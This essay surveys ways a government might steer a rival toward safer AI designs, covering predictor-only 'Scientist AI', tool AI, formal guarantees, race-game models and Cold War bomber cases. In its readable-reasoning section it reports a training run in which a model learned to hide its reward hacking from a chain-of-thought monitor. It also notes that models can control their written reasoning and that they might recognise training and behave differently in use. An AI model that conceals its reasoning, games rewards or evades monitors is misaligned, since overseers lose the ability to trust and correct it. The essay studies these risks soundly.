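Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice.

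They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them, 10,000 in all. If only one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the real share could be far larger. For example, a predictor that wrongly classed flattery as harmless might make thousands of these errors for that one reason.

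They expect *C* to be small because nothing directly drives training to search for dangerous predictors when it never rewards consequences. This argument is plausible, but no measurement yet supports it. Researchers could test the theory by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none would not prove it.

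*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a difficulty for any plan that relies on honesty. An honest answer is the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Developers can reward true answers when they know the truth, but they can't directly reward honesty, because they can't see what an uninterpretable system believes. A system trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor must express its reasoning in explicit statements whose probabilities feed into the final answer, so a justification that didn't support the answer would tend to increase its training error. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since a system might have beliefs it can't put into words.

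Nobody has yet shown how a complete Scientist AI performs. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded to build it, had about 40 staff and no settled product in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. LawZero's *Research* page presents theory and some experiments on existing language models. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the relabelling stage but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical testing to future work.

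LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is right, a rival will care about more than accuracy. The design gives up training that rewards a system for getting things done in the world. The system also withholds some answers, and its more careful mode of reasoning takes extra computation. The safety-performance trade-off could therefore be large even if the predictor's forecasts were excellent.

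Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. This guardrail could reach a rival much sooner than a complete alternative to agents. But like other safety technology given to a rival, it might lead the rival to buy more agents.

### Narrow services and tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could obtain the full range of AI abilities from many separate services. Each service would do a limited task, and some would help build new services. To develop a drug, for example, one service could propose molecules, another could predict which are poisonous, and another could plan the laboratory tests. No single system would need a long-term goal of its own. People could decide what passes from one service to the next, compare the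 work of two independent services, or replace a service that performed badly.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the danger in systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build what he calls tool AI instead. A program that plays Go better than any person is very capable but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre thinks people could combine such tools into sophisticated systems and still oversee them, as long as the tools' controllability keeps pace with their abilities.

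Unlike Scientist AI, narrow tools have a long record. They beat the best human players at chess and Go years ago, and using one for a well-defined task may involve no loss of performance. The loss appears when work spans several tasks. An agent that finds a software fault, repairs it, tests the repair and installs it saves the time of the people who would otherwise move the work between four separate tools. Neither Drexler's report nor Aguirre's summary of his proposal measures how much a rival would lose by keeping people in those roles.

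Companies' choices suggest that they expect the loss to be large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observed in early 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general agents. But a company can keep most of the profit from an agent while other people bear much of the risk, so its choice is only a rough guide to what a cautious government would prefer. Patriquin also reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, which gives companies some commercial reason to limit what their systems can do.

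Aguirre proposes to strengthen that pressure through the law. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from it. This would make the dangerous approach more expensive relative to the safer one, so it would steer developers instead of merely slowing them. But a government can impose such liability only on companies within its jurisdiction, so it would work better for steering the initiator's own developers than a rival's.

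### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want proof that an AI system will stay within set limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three things such a proof would need: a mathematical model of the world that the system affects, a precise statement of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system complies. For an electricity grid, engineers could describe the power lines in equations and require that no line ever carry more than its rated load. The verifier would then look for a proof that the AI's instructions always keep every line within this limit.

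The guarantee is only as good as the model and the statement being proved. A proof about power lines doesn't cover an AI system that persuades an operator to switch off the verifier. For general agents, even defining harm is extremely hard. Bengio and colleagues need such a definition for their guardrail. They say that a definition that a powerful system couldn't exploit would arguably already solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI do what people intend.

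Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page includes work reporting that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. Formal verification means proving that a program does what its written specification requires. If it becomes easy enough, developers could verify the software that restricts an agent's permissions or isolates it from a network, even though they could not verify the agent itself. A rival might find this attractive because the same software would protect its agents from hijacking with little loss of performance.

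### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a monitoring program can read this text and stop a model that is planning something forbidden. Developers give up little by using this method, because the written reasoning also helps the model solve difficult problems, and they already use it. It would therefore be the easiest safety method for a rival to accept. But it works only if the text keeps reflecting what the model is doing, and a training run at Google showed that this can change quickly.

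*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

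If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have taken 126 at the end, after the 26 per cent increase. The number it took without mentioning them in its text would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the behaviour was getting worse.

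It was a small run and Google did not use it for any production model, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. But in a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty itself taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

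Developers could avoid this mistake and still lose the benefit of readable reasoning as their models improve. Lindsey writes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what their reasoning contains. Cheng reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist.

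*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This would be progress toward agents that people can trust if the testers checked the finished work, but Google's experience is a reason for caution if the testers relied on what the models wrote about their work.

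Researchers could look inside models instead of relying on what the models write. This field, interpretability, once aimed at a full account of how a model works. Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from that goal to more practical problems. In December 2026 Anthropic's team announced a similar change, toward safety work that could help within about 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey warned that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

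Models may also be able to notice some kinds of interference with their internal activity. Researchers at LawZero disturbed this activity in open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, then asked the models which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes disturb models in similar ways during training, the researchers suggest a model might learn to recognise that it is being trained. Such a model might behave well in training and differently in use.

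Of the alternatives a state could offer its rival, readable reasoning takes the fewest resources to offer but is also the easiest to lose. A rival could adopt it sincerely and then damage it while trying to reduce cheating by its models. Competitive pressure makes this more likely because a developer in a hurry has less time to compare what a model writes with what it does.

### Turning a safe system into an agent

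A very good predictor or tool might be only a few steps from becoming an agent. For example, a government that wants to win a negotiation could write a program that lists 1,000 possible messages, uses a predictor to estimate which is most likely to succeed, sends that message, records the reply and starts again. The program as a whole pursues a goal even though the predictor has none. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that economic competition would push developers toward building agents, since systems that can act and choose what to learn will outperform those that wait for people.

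Bengio and colleagues accept that people will build agents on top of their predictor. They want the code that turns the predictor into an agent to be separate and readable by auditors, with the guardrail checking each action. In the negotiation example, an auditor could see the goal in the program and change it. An agent built this way might be considerably safer than one that acquired its goals in training, because the predictor would have no goal of its own that deceiving the operator would serve.

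But the more actions the program searches through, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages are harmful and the guardrail wrongly approves 2 per cent of those. Two harmful messages will remain, and if threats or lies are the most effective way to win, the program will choose one of them. The paper doesn't claim to establish safety when agents are built on the predictor, when several predictors interact, or when someone deliberately misuses the system. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

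Drexler replied that developers with a wide range of capable services would gain less from adding a single all-purpose agent, and could use those services to guard against dangerous agents. Aguirre relies on legal limits, including caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Both replies are more convincing where the government wants to prevent the conversion. A rival government could order the conversion itself, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when control matters most. An initiator should therefore prefer approaches that would leave the rival's AI safer even after someone turned it into an agent. A predictor without hidden goals might meet that test, but an approval step that an official can switch off would not.

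### What an outsider could see

An initiator also has to know whether its rival has changed approach. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as training leading models requires many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. But chips and data centres mainly show how large a project is, and the same data centre could be used to train an autonomous agent one month and a Scientist AI the next.

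Most signs that would distinguish the approaches are inside the laboratory or in how people use the system. The following comparison is inferred from how each approach works.

| Approach | What an outsider could look for | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Relabelled training data and no rewards for real-world results | The evidence is in private training records |
| Narrow services | Separate systems with separate permissions | A hidden program could run them as one agent |
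| Tool AI | Rules requiring a person to approve actions | Operators could approve everything or remove the rule |
| Mathematical guarantees | A proof that outsiders can check | The proof may cover a different version or leave out the main danger |
| Readable reasoning | Published reasoning and tests of whether it matches behaviour | The model may leave out what matters |

Foreign researchers can check whether an open-weight model hides its shortcuts or resists correction, but they can't be sure that the version a government uses in secret is the same. For closed models, they may have to rely on what the developer tells them. Google discovered what had happened to its model's reasoning by analysing its own training run, and a foreign government would not normally have the records needed to do that.

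## Formal models of races in risky technology

A rival that knows of a safer approach may still reject it for fear of losing a race. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races, with developers competing for a prize while risking a disaster that would harm them all. In most of these models, a developer chooses how much to invest in safety or how fast to go. Few models include a choice between two kinds of technology, so this work is only indirectly relevant to steering a rival's investment. It is more useful for predicting how a competitor will respond when its inputs become more expensive, when its rival holds back, or when it learns how much progress its rival has made.

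### When expensive computing makes AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. Each developer buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance, so a developer with 60 units of performance against a rival's 40 wins 60 per cent of the time. A developer with a safety level of *s* avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), which is one half when *s* is 1 and three quarters when *s* is 3. In the basic version, either developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize for both.

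Each developer pays for all of its own safety work but shares the benefit with its rival, whereas its gains in performance come partly at the rival's expense. Both developers therefore invest less in safety than they would under a binding agreement.

Three numbers determine what a price increase does. Safety grows with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, performance grows at a rate β, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if

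θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose α and β are both 1 and a developer halves everything it buys. If θ is 0, its safety level halves too. If θ is 2, the weaker system is four times as easy to make safe, so its safety level doubles despite the halved spending.

Jensen's online essay *Safety and performance with competing managers* has a simpler version that two people could solve by hand. Two developers buy safety and performance directly, and performance has no effect on the difficulty of safety. The first developer's expected payoff is

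(*s*₁/(1 + *s*₁)) × (*s*₂/(1 + *s*₂)) × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − *r*(*s*₁ + *p*₁).

The first two terms multiply to give the chance that nobody causes a disaster. The third is the developer's chance of winning, and the last is what it pays. Neither developer wants to change its purchases when both choose

*s*/(1 + *s*)³ = 2*r* and *p* = (*s*/(1 + *s*))²/4*r*.

At a price of 0.04, each developer buys 1.85 units of safety and 2.63 of performance, and the chance of a safe outcome is 42 per cent. At 0.05, each buys 1.42 and 1.73, and the chance falls to about 34.5 per cent. Although the developers cut performance by a third and safety by less than a quarter, the risk rises because both buy less safety and lower performance does nothing to offset this in this version of the model.

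This can reverse under the full paper's assumption that higher performance makes safety harder. The results below change only θ and keep the simple version's other settings.

| θ | Safe outcome at a price of 0.04 | Safe outcome at a price of 0.05 | Each developer's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 34.5% | Falls from 2.63 to 1.73 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 44.4% | Falls from 0.93 to 0.74 |
| 2 | 62.7% | 63.3% | Falls from 0.65 to 0.58 |

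When θ is 1, both developers choose a safety level of exactly 2 at any price. When θ is 2, the price increase helps by less than one percentage point, whereas it causes a loss of nearly eight points when θ is 0. The sizes of these effects would differ under other settings.

Jensen and colleagues did not estimate θ for real systems, and they checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values instead of proving them. The reasoning of more capable AI models has recently been difficult to read, which suggests that θ is above zero. We don't know whether it is above α/β, so a government that restricts a rival's chips can't tell from Jensen and colleagues' model whether it is making the rival's AI safer.

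A measure that distinguishes between safe and unsafe work depends less on θ. A follow-up with Trager and Emery-Xu, which Jensen summarised in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compared several such measures. Subsidies restricted to safety research did better than general discounts on computing. Subsidies for developers that would meet a certified safety level, or penalties for those that would not, could do considerably better still. But both need an auditor who can examine a developer's plans, and a rival state is unlikely to admit one sent by the initiator.

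### Helping one side

Governments can rarely change prices for everyone equally, and a chip restriction or a subsidy usually favours one side. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors can no longer realistically win and it can concentrate on safety. A small discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because the developer still has to race and now has more resources to do so. The favourable result also assumes that performance is valuable only as a way to beat the rival. A state that wants powerful AI for its army or its economy would keep pushing for performance even without a competitor.

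If only a moderate discount is possible, the best recipient depends on θ, which measures how much harder performance makes safety. When θ is high, helping the laggard backfires because two evenly matched developers both cut corners on safety. Helping the leader is better, though at very high values of θ it is better to help neither. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the leader backfires because the laggard neglects safety to keep up.

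Whether it is better to help the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. If it believes that safety is expensive, its rival believes that safety is very cheap, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious one is better. If it is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to help the reckless one. A discount for the cautious developer frightens its reckless rival into reducing safety, while a discount for the reckless developer puts it under less pressure, and the cautious one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

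The effect of narrowing the gap between rivals also depends on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology until it catches up, so narrowing the gap raises the danger. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it will gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

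A policy of keeping a rival slightly behind may create the most dangerous position in the model, because a hostile and capable state has the strongest reason to gamble when it expects to lose by a small margin. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that safety improvements can partly or wholly cancel their own benefit. If states have been avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to deploy it.

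### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms makes each put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

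When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Extra resources always speed up AGI. When the number of competitors is below the same critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk per success in a race between two states but reduce it in a crowded industry. It isn't obvious which case fits the United States and China, since each contains several competing companies.

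Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a similar race from the point where AI can automate programming for AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With two companies, this takes about 28 months and carries a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three, it takes 18 months and the chance is 75 per cent, and with four, about 15 months and 81 per cent. Gan fitted the model to the three-company figures, which are assumptions from another group's scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

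Gan then required the three companies to devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent, because the companies offset part of the added protection by going faster. With the same share devoted to safety, a common limit on computing power for research into stronger models cut the chance to 4 per cent. A steering plan that measures only how much a rival devotes to safety therefore has a serious problem, since the rival could devote far more and remain dangerous.

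An initiator may hope that its restraint will encourage its rival to show restraint too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so. Gan found that if *N* companies start at about the same speed and one slows a little, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company keeps whether it wins or not. That multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three, and 8 for four. One competitor's restraint is therefore more likely to spread between two states than among several companies, but even in the best case it achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

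In Gan's model, if every company immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private. They can also release a model's weights without releasing the research behind it. Chinese companies' preference for open-weight models therefore doesn't create the conditions that Gan described, though it may reduce what a developer can gain from a short lead.

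### Whether danger discourages a rival

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the US-China race to a single choice. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline will gain by accelerating if

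(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 12. If the danger reduces payoffs by 10, both countries accelerate and receive 60 each, compared with 70 each at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the danger reduces payoffs by 15, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so both can stay at the baseline pace as long as each trusts the other to do so.

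RAND's model is about pace, but it also works for a choice of approach if both approaches lead to the same prize. The baseline becomes the more controllable approach, and acceleration becomes the more dangerous one. If the harm from the danger is 10, raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.35 reduces the gain from the dangerous approach from 12 to 9, which is less than the harm, so mutual restraint becomes stable. A modest improvement in the safer approach's chances can be enough, even if it still wins less than half the time.

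However, this works only if the initiator is restrained as well. Once one country has chosen the dangerous approach, both will suffer *c* whatever the other does, so the other should also choose the dangerous approach if that improves its chance of winning. In this model, an initiator that keeps building dangerous agents can't steer its rival by convincing it that such agents are dangerous. It would have to make the safer approach at least as likely to win, or share enough of the benefits that losing no longer mattered.

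In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe also cancels out of competitors' decisions. It would strike everyone regardless of who caused it, so they race as if it did not exist, however large it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, and when the danger is high, only holding back is stable.

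The two models differ on whether one competitor's restraint makes everyone safer. A leader whose own systems create the danger can reduce it by pausing, while a competitor who expects someone else to cause the disaster gains nothing by pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the leader pauses, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, fear of catastrophe would be more likely to restrain the United States, which leads, than China. A Chinese attempt to steer the United States by demonstrating danger might then be more likely to succeed than an American attempt to steer China the same way.

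Abraham and colleagues also considered a race that lasts for many rounds. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and let *C* and *F* be what a country earns in the meantime from the baseline and from accelerating alone. If countries pick one pace and keep to it, staying at the baseline is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the earlier example with a danger cost of 10, accelerating still has a net advantage of 2. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, the baseline has to earn 0.22 more per round to cancel that advantage. If the chance is one in two, it has to earn 2 more. Selling useful, controllable AI could therefore keep a country on the safer path while AGI seems distant. As AGI seems closer, present earnings matter less relative to the prize.

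The model assumes that the countries are alike, agree about the risks and know each other's incentives. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second mover might do better than the first, which would remove much of the reason to race. Chinese companies that profit by adopting and cheaply improving on others' advances may already have some of that advantage.

Sabotage makes the outlook worse. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China as able to sabotage each other's progress. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike increases the instability. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added accumulating risks to both countries,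 such as misuse or loss of control. Repeated encounters can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurt it in Root's, so the prospect of decades of dealings between the United States and China doesn't settle whether they will cooperate. If an initiator tries to make agents unattractive by showing that it can hijack them, Root's analysis suggests that the rival's best reply may be to hijack the initiator's agents.

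### What each side knows about the other

Any state that tries to influence a rival with a display also reveals information about its own progress. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when such information is dangerous. In its model, two states with different levels of capability decide how much capability to give up for safety, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without a disaster. The danger depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

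Learning about a rival can have two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety to win. In an extremely decisive race where both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is

gap in capability ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival succeeds safely. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of one half. A gap of 0.09 gives one tenth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 per cent because the states are closer together.

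When small leads matter less, public knowledge is safer than secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their model with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. In satellites the two countries really were close, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations,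 and there are other explanations for what happened. For example, South Africa's neighbours may have been unable to race even if they had known about the weapons.

An initiator should therefore be careful about displaying AI that is only slightly better than its rival's. The rival might learn that a safer approach works, but it could also learn that the race is close.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how a race depends on firms knowing whether a rival has stopped, as opposed to what it can do. It models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If each immediately learns when the other has stopped, they stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Both also continue until disaster if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

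Better monitoring usually helps, but with a moderate level of trust it can at first do harm, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* identifies a related problem when companies use AI internally before releasing it. The longer they can hide a new model, the larger the lead they can build before a rival responds, and the harder it is to keep both companies at a safe pace.

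### Choosing what to build

Economic models of the direction of research are more relevant to steering, because the researchers in them choose between projects. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that competition distorts this choice in two ways. Firms race toward easy but less valuable projects, and they pursue difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the benefit.

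A simple example shows how racing can favour the quicker project. Suppose two developers can each build an autonomous agent worth 60 in one year or a more controllable system worth 100 in two. The first to finish takes the whole market, and they split it if they tie. If both build the controllable system, each gets 50, but either could get 60 by switching to the agent. If one builds the agent, the other gets 30 by also building it and nothing by building the controllable system. Both therefore build the agent and get 30 each, though either would have chosen the controllable system without a rival.

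Making the controllable system more valuable would help less than ensuring that it can still succeed when it arrives late. If it were worth 130, neither developer would want to abandon it first, but a developer who expected the other to build the agent would still build one too. If the controllable system could still earn 40 after a rival's agent was on the market, a developer facing such a rival would keep building it. A government could help by buying only systems that meet its rules on human approval, which would leave part of the market open to the slower developer. Like Aguirre's liability rules, this would mainly steer the government's own developers.

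The example assumes that the quicker project is also the more dangerous one, which Bryan and Lemus did not study. They conclude that to correct the direction of research, a government has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Ordinary patents and prizes don't do this, and in an earlier version of the abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warned that such policies may even leave society worse off than no policy at all. An initiator would need to know which safer systems its rival had passed over, and it is likely to have the least evidence about those projects.

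In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), competition draws too many resources into the areas with the highest returns, which aren't always the easiest, so researchers tackle good problems too soon. A researcher who joins a crowded field lowers everyone else's chance of making the discovery but doesn't bear that loss. If autonomous agents offer the highest returns in AI, this would help explain why developers crowd into them and leave alternatives such as Scientist AI to a small nonprofit. It would also suggest that safer approaches need a higher private return, since an approach can be very valuable to society and still attract few researchers.

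*Competition and Quality in Science*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, provides some empirical evidence that racing lowers quality. It used data from structural biology and found that researchers did the same kind of work faster and worse when projects were more competitive. This finding supports models in which competitors skimp on quality more than models in which they choose a different project.

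*Two Ways to the Top* models a race in which competitors choose between two methods of innovation, one of which Andrews calls "crazy". Making the crazy method cheaper leads a follower to try harder when it is far behind but less hard when it is close. Falling far behind hurts the follower less, and moving far ahead benefits the leader less. If the effect also runs in reverse, making a dangerous AI approach more expensive would lead a rival to try less hard when it is far behind but harder when it is close. A state using this strategy would then have to estimate the gap correctly before it acted, and revise its plan as the gap changed.

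## Cold War cases: bombers, submarines and missile defence

We can't learn from models of races alone how a real government responds when a rival tries to make some weapons more attractive to it than others. American officials and later writers have claimed that the United States redirected Soviet military effort by keeping its bombers, threatening Soviet missile submarines and announcing a plan for missile defence. To show that any of these worked, we would need to know that the Soviet Union did more of something than it would have done without American pressure. To count as steering toward safety, the extra effort would also have to be diverted from something more dangerous. Historians can only estimate what the Soviet Union would have bought without that pressure, though they can count the weapons it did buy.

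### Bombers and Soviet air defence

By the mid-1960s the United States had long-range missiles that no air defence could stop, so it needed bombers less. One argument for keeping them was that the Soviet Union would have to pay to defend against them. In January 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, used this as part of his case for buying bombers, according to Ekman. James Schlesinger, who took the same post in 1973, was more explicit. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) quotes a December 1974 memorandum from Schlesinger to President Gerald Ford supporting the B-1, a new bomber that could fly close to the ground. Schlesinger expected it to "force large air defense expenditures", using money that the Soviet Union might otherwise spend on programmes that worried the United States more. He made a similar argument for cruise missiles, which fly low and steer themselves to a target.

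The Soviet Union built an enormous air defence. In *Organizational and Bureaucratic Politics in Soviet Defense Decisionmaking*, Lepingwell (1988) counted more than 9,000 surface-to-air missiles, about 2,200 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 radars. The force employed half a million people and had about six interceptors for every bomber in the US Strategic Air Command, according to Quinlivan's *Soviet Strategic Air Defense* (1989). The United States had instead favoured bombers over interceptors. Department of Defense figures for the 1977 fiscal year list 419 B-52 bombers but only 322 interceptors, more than half of them in the National Guard.

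Estimates of Soviet spending on air defence are much less certain than counts of the weapons. Balzer writes that the Soviet Union spent 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence in the 1960s, and Ekman repeats an estimate of $120 billion for surface-to-air missiles alone. Lepingwell cites American intelligence figures in which the air defence service received a larger share of the budget than the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based nuclear missiles.

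The evidence for a further rise in the 1980s is weaker. Balzer's 2024 article describes an 8 per cent increase in spending on air defence in the middle of the decade. Balzer's earlier article in The Strategy Bridge, *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, cites the same book for an 8 per cent increase in annual defence budgets as a whole. The difference is large, because if air defence took 15 per cent of the budget, increasing it by 8 per cent would add only 1.2 per cent to the total.

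The United States also spent more than $20 billion on its fleet of 100 B-1s, though it would probably have spent some of that on other bombers or missiles anyway. To know whether it got a good bargain, we would have to compare the extra amount it spent with the extra amount the Soviet Union spent, and neither figure is known.

The best evidence that bombers could impose costs comes from a change in how American and British crews flew them. In the 1950s bombers flew high, where Soviet radars could track them long enough for defenders to shoot several times. Quinlivan gives one planning estimate of 0.8 for the chance that a Soviet missile of the period would destroy its target. If that was right, 4 of every 100 bombers would survive two independent shots each, and 20 would survive if defenders had time for only one. From 1959 American crews trained to fly low, where the curve of the earth hid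 them from each radar until they were close, which could leave defenders time for only one shot. In practice the defenders' odds were worse, because the main Soviet missile probably couldn't hit anything below 5,000 feet.

The Soviet Union had to buy another kind of missile to shoot down low-flying bombers, and a great many launchers, since each covered only a small area. It also had to keep the older missiles, because American crews could still fly high. Its interceptors needed radars that could pick out a bomber against the ground, and it had to link its ground radars so that it didn't lose track of a bomber passing from one to the next. Quinlivan describes this as a thirty-year response to a tactic that depended more on the crews' skill and courage than on new technology. The competition became less favourable to the United States once the Soviet Union had largely solved the problem in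 the 1980s. By then the United States was paying for the B-2, a stealth bomber meant to get past the new defences.

The Soviet Union might have bought much of this air defence anyway. Balzer argues that Germany's 1941 invasion and its bombing of Moscow left Soviet leaders with a lasting fear of air attack. From 1945 until the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces. In the 1960s McNamara cut back American air defences and development of a new low-flying bomber, hoping that the Soviet Union would show restraint too, but it kept spending heavily on air defence. Balzer uses this to criticise McNamara's faith in restraint, but the fact that spending continued after the pressure eased also weakens the claim that American bombers drove it. The evidence is imperfect because the United States still had hundreds of B-52s.

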